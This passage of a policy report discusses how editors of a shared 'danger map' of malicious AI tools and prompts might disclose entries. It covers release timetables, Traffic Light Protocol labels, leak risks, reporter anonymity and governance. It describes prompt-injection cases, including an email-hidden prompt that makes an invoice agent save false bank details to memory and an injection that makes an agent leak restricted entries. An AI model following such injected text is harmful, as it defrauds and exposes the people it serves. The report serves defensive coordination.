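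The narrowest option is to tell only the victims and whoever can fix the fault. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, staff who find a flaw in someone else's software normally email the vendor's security team or send a private report through GitHub, and avoid public trackers. This works well when one organisation is responsible for the fault, but badly for a prompt that takes over many different agents, because nobody has a list of everyone who runs them.

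Editors can also share an entry with a group of trusted members. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that some AI companies have held back their most advanced models so that key partners could patch vulnerabilities before the wide release. This gives the partners a head start, but companies outside the group have to wait for the wide release.

Delaying publication gives developers time to fix the problem. The delay should end on a set date, because an entry that will be published only "once fixed" could stay secret for ever if no patch is possible.

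Under the remaining options, editors publish only part of the entry. They can publish a summary and reserve the logs and attack text for people who apply to see them, but then most readers have to trust the editors' verdict. They can also replace the attack text with a detection rule or a harmless test. The test is safer than the rule because it gives attackers less help in rewording their prompts.

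### The Traffic Light Protocol

Restricted sharing only works if recipients know how far they may pass information on. Security teams mark this with the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. It defines four labels, plus a stricter version of one of them. The last column below suggests a use for each on a danger map.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use |
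|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | A victim's name during an investigation |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Text of a working prompt, for developers |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Detection rules and temporary protections |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Early warning of a new attack class |
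| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Malicious tools and harmless tests |

Whoever shares the information chooses the label and can add further limits. A recipient who wants to share it more widely has to ask them first.

AMBER+STRICT is a better label than RED for a dangerous prompt because it lets the whole team work on the problem. Under RED, an engineer who received the prompt could not show it to the colleague who maintains the filter.

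An AMBER warning can reach more people than the name suggests, because recipients may share it with their clients, meaning anyone who receives cybersecurity services from them. A warning sent to a shop may stay in the shop, but a security company with 5,000 customers could legitimately pass the same warning to all of them.

The rule works in only one direction. According to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), a company that pays an outside firm to handle its security may not show that firm an AMBER warning without permission. This is awkward for small companies, many of which have no one else who could act on the warning. Editors can solve this by adding a line that allows sharing with the recipient's security providers, and the guide includes suggested wording. The guide also lets recipients use restricted information to protect others without showing them the document.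 For instance, a provider that receives an AMBER+STRICT warning could block a malicious address for all its customers without telling them where the address came from.

TLP is not legally binding, and a label does not exempt a document from freedom-of-information laws. But a sharing group can require its own members to follow the labels. FS-ISAC, which shares threat information between financial companies, has put TLP in its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*.

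TLP labels have no expiry date, so a danger map's editors would have to add one to each restricted entry. FIRST also designed TLP mainly for people sharing with other people, and leaves the details of automated exchanges to their designers. If a company's agent reads the map, the label on an entry is only text in its context, and a prompt injection could make the agent send the entry to a stranger. The software that serves the map should therefore check the label before it gives an agent any restricted text.

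### Releasing a tool and a prompt

The two invented entries described earlier show why one timetable won't suit every entry. The first is Example Invoice Matcher 2.3.1, a malicious tool that sends suppliers' bank details to an outside server. The second is a prompt hidden in an email that makes Example Invoice Agent 4.2 save false bank details to its memory. Day 0 is the day the editors confirm each entry, and the other dates are illustrative.

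| When | Malicious tool | Reusable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The registry and known victims receive the full entry | The agent's developer receives the full text and replay results. Known victims learn which memory entries to delete |
| Day 1 | The public learns the name, publisher, version, file hash, behaviour and how to remove it | Developers of similar agents receive the full text, marked AMBER+STRICT. The affected agent's users learn which setting to change |
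| Day 7 | Vetted researchers can obtain the file | Members receive the detection rule and a harmless test |
| Day 30 | The public receives a fuller account, with a rough number of victims | The public learns the attack class, the conditions, the products tested and the harmless test |
| Day 90 | Editors check for copies under other names | Editors decide whether to publish the rule. The full text stays restricted |

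The warning about the tool goes out almost at once because secrecy protects hardly anyone. The registry can take the tool down, but it often can't identify everyone who downloaded it, so most victims will find out only from the public warning. If 40 more companies install the tool each day, waiting until day 30 would add about 1,200 victims. The only good reason to wait a few hours is to save the file and the evidence before the publisher notices.

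The prompt's text goes to developers first because they can protect every user of a hosted agent with one change. Developers of similar agents also need the exact text, since a harmless test may not show whether their filters would stop the real attack. Users need only the temporary protection, such as preventing the agent from saving anything it reads in an email. Attackers can learn something from that advice, but far less than they would from the text.

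By day 30, the public learns about the attack even if the developer has not fixed it. Otherwise a slow developer could keep its customers ignorant by doing nothing. The full text of the attack has no release date because it could still work against agents that nobody updates. If the text starts circulating among criminals, publishing it does less extra harm, as the break-even test shows, and the editors can reconsider.

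The editors should also move faster if attacks are already under way. If three companies report false bank details in the same week, the editors should immediately publish the description and the temporary protection, but share the prompt only with developers.

### A suspected leak at Microsoft

The best-known recent test of restricted sharing is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives selected security companies early details of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), the programme notified its partners about critical flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. The first known attacks, on 7 July, let intruders steal encryption keys and so keep their access even after a company had installed the patch.

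Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and discloses vulnerabilities, thought a partner had probably used the confidential details to build the attack. Microsoft blamed groups linked to China. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak. The timing is suspicious but does not prove there was a leak. The attackers could have found the flaws independently or learned of them from someone outside the programme.

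Without waiting for proof of misuse, Microsoft stopped giving working attack code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). These companies now receive a general written description instead. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, supports tighter limits and notes that this was not the first such episode.

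The same compromise would protect less in a map of prompts. An attacker with a written description of a software flaw still has to write code to exploit it, but a detailed description of a prompt injection is almost the prompt itself. A member who can't be trusted with the text therefore shouldn't receive a close paraphrase either.

The risk of a leak also depends on how many people receive a prompt. Suppose each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. If 20 developers receive it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If 120 members receive it, about the size of the alliance behind SAFE, the chance rises to 70%. Editors can discourage leaks by giving each recipient slightly different wording, so that they can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. They need to check that every version still works.

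There are also strong arguments for wider access. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security told Infosecurity Magazine that defenders can identify new attack patterns better when more organisations contribute evidence. Companies that see nothing in return are unlikely to keep contributing. Outside researchers also find many of the flaws, and Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that they lack legal protection and a way to distribute what they find. It recommends a central organisation to pass flaw reports on to everyone affected, and offers wording developers can adopt to protect good-faith research.

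These arguments mostly concern different parts of an entry. Fowler's shared patterns don't require 120 companies to hold the text of a working attack, and the SharePoint case gives no reason to hide the name of a malicious tool. Wide access to warnings and tests, with narrow access to attack text, would address most of both sides' concerns. Researchers are harder to accommodate because some of them need the attack text. They could apply for access to particular entries, under the same rules whether they are students or work for a large security company.

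### Keeping reporters anonymous

A warning about a malicious tool rarely needs to name the victims, but it can still identify one. If a plug-in has only three customers, readers of an entry about it can narrow the victim down to those three. The editors should ask those customers before publishing, or describe the evidence without mentioning that a user reported it.

Statistics that combine several categories can identify an organisation even when no single category is rare. Imagine a database of 1,000 reports in which 20 come from water companies, 30 come from Portugal, 50 involve an agent that answers the phone and 200 involve exposed customer data. If these categories were unrelated, the expected number of reports in all four would be 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.006, so any report that does fall into all four is almost certainly the only one. If only one Portuguese water company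 uses such an agent, anyone who knows which company it is can tell from the statistics that it exposed its customers' data.

Coarser categories help. The same report could appear under "utilities", "southern Europe" and "customer service", together with ten others. Pustozerova and colleagues, who recommend such categories, do not propose a minimum number of reports for each. Suppose the database publishes only groups of at least five. The group of 11 passes, but two problems remain:

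- **Subtraction.** If the database also publishes a count of 10 for electricity and gas companies in the same region, a reader can subtract it from 11 and find the one water company.
- **Identical outcomes.** If all 11 reports involve exposed customer data, a reader who knows that a company is in the group also knows what happened to it.

The noise that differential privacy adds deals with both. Formally, a publishing method *M* satisfies differential privacy if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ by one report, and any set of possible results *S*,

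Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

In other words, the database would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing without that report. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two likelihoods must be, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 20% chance that the water company filed a report. With ε = 1, the published figure can multiply the odds by at most 2.7, raising that estimate to about 40%. With ε = 0.1, the estimate can rise only to about 22%.

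Adding noise makes the published counts less accurate. With the usual kind of noise for counts, a published figure is within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time at ε = 1, and within 30 at ε = 0.1. Even an error of 3 makes a count of 2 meaningless. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that rare combinations may disappear under the noise, and in a young field a rare combination may be the new attack that everyone needs to hear about. The people who run the map should publish that attack as a warning, with the victim's details removed, and add noise only to the map's statistics.

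Differential privacy also protects individual reports rather than the companies that file them, so hiding the presence of a company with ten reports in one category takes about ten times as much noise. The protection weakens each time another table counts the same report. If five tables each count it at ε = 1, the total is ε = 5, and the odds could change by a factor of 148.

### Who should run the map?

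Whoever runs the map will decide who counts as trusted, so the choice of operator matters as much as the release rules. The table compares four possible operators.

| Operator | Independence | Legal exposure of reporters | Access for small firms and researchers | Risk as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor alliance | Weak, since members may judge their own products | Contracts bind members, but not courts or regulators | Depends on the members | One store, holding competitors' secrets |
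| Non-profit | Depends on the board and funders | Much the same | Good if the public part is free | One store |
| Government body | Independent of vendors but not of politics | Possible legal protection, but agencies may share reports | Often favours essential industries | One store that foreign states would want |
| Federation | Spreads control, though someone must set the rules | Differs between countries and members | Uneven | Several smaller stores |

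SAFE belongs in the first row despite its promise of independent governance. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that five technology companies led the drafting. According to Axios, the draft would allow independent researchers to take part. That would make SAFE more open than many industry schemes.

A non-profit is not necessarily independent. In May 2026 eight US communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, set up a non-profit to share information about cyber threats. T-Mobile's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) states that the founders' security chiefs make up its first board. That is sensible for companies protecting their own networks, but it would be a poor arrangement for a map that might have to list a founder's product as dangerous.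 MITRE, also a non-profit, runs a scheme that accepts incident reports from anyone but gives anonymised data only to trusted contributors.

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. Government and industry engineers check each vulnerability, remove duplicates and decide which to fix first. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that participation is voluntary and that Gold Eagle discloses vulnerabilities through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Companies still have to consider how the scheme will handle liability and confidentiality. Gold Eagle covers software faults rather than dangerous tools and prompts, but a government-run map would raise some of the same questions.

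Outsiders can't easily tell who sees what in Gold Eagle. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, but the government did not name them. Gold reports that the government also declined to name the other companies taking part. There may be good security reasons for withholding the names. With a danger map, though, a small company should at least be able to find out whether its competitors receive warnings that it doesn't.

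Government bodies can also change quickly. CISA helps to run Gold Eagle, but Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported in October that CISA had no visible role in the government's next AI security project, a White House task force. The law is unsettled too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives companies some protection when they share signs of an attack and requires federal agencies to pass those signs to one another, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) reported in mid-November that the Act was close to expiring. A company deciding whether to report in 2027 may not know which protections will apply.

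CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, prefers a federated system, in which one central authority sets minimum requirements and other organisations adapt them to their own fields. CSET wants an independent outside body to receive reports through mandatory, voluntary and public channels. It points to healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. A federated map could let a hospital group and a bank group each handle their own reports while using the same identifiers for tools.

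"Federated" can also mean that each organisation stores its own evidence and shares only an index. This avoids one large store of working attacks, but it doesn't by itself reduce the average loss. Suppose a single store has a 2% chance of a breach each year. If ten separate stores each have the same chance and hold a tenth of the prompts, there is an 18% chance that at least one is breached. Either way, attackers get 2% of the collection a year on average. Federation makes a total loss very unlikely but a small loss much more likely, and the average loss is higher if the smaller stores have weaker security.

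Storing less is a better defence. Unlike FLARE-AI, which can avoid storing reports, a map has to store its entries. It could still keep attack text separate from the public index, delete credentials and private messages from the evidence, and move old prompts to storage with no internet connection.

A non-profit with board seats for victims, small companies and outside researchers looks like the best operator for the map, with government agencies receiving it rather than owning it. The non-profit would need steady funding that didn't come mainly from the companies whose tools it lists.

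### Correction, appeal and removal

Restricted entries make appeals harder, because a publisher can't challenge an accusation it can't see. A tool's publisher should receive the verdict and a summary of the evidence whenever members start blocking the tool, even if the entry isn't public yet. If the publisher appears to be the attacker, the editors should secure the evidence before notifying it.

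Corrections also have to reach everyone who received the mistake. Suppose the editors list a harmless invoice tool as dangerous, and 50 members pass the AMBER warning to 200 clients each. Up to 10,000 companies may be blocking the tool, but the editors have contact details for only the 50 members. Each entry should have a permanent identifier and version number, so that members' software can check for changes and lift the block automatically. Members who passed on the warning should have to pass on the correction. The corrected entry should keep a short note of what changed, because clients who remember the warning will otherwise wonder why it vanished.

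People who want an entry removed need different changes. A victim who recognises itself in an entry needs the identifying detail taken out, but the warning can usually stay. An honest publisher needs the verdict against it withdrawn. A developer who has fixed a flaw in a tool needs a new entry for the new version, but the old entry should remain for people who never updated.

Removing a prompt after publication is the least effective safeguard, since anyone may have copied it. The editors should still take down text they released by mistake and tell developers how long it was public, so that the developers can treat it as an attack already in circulation.
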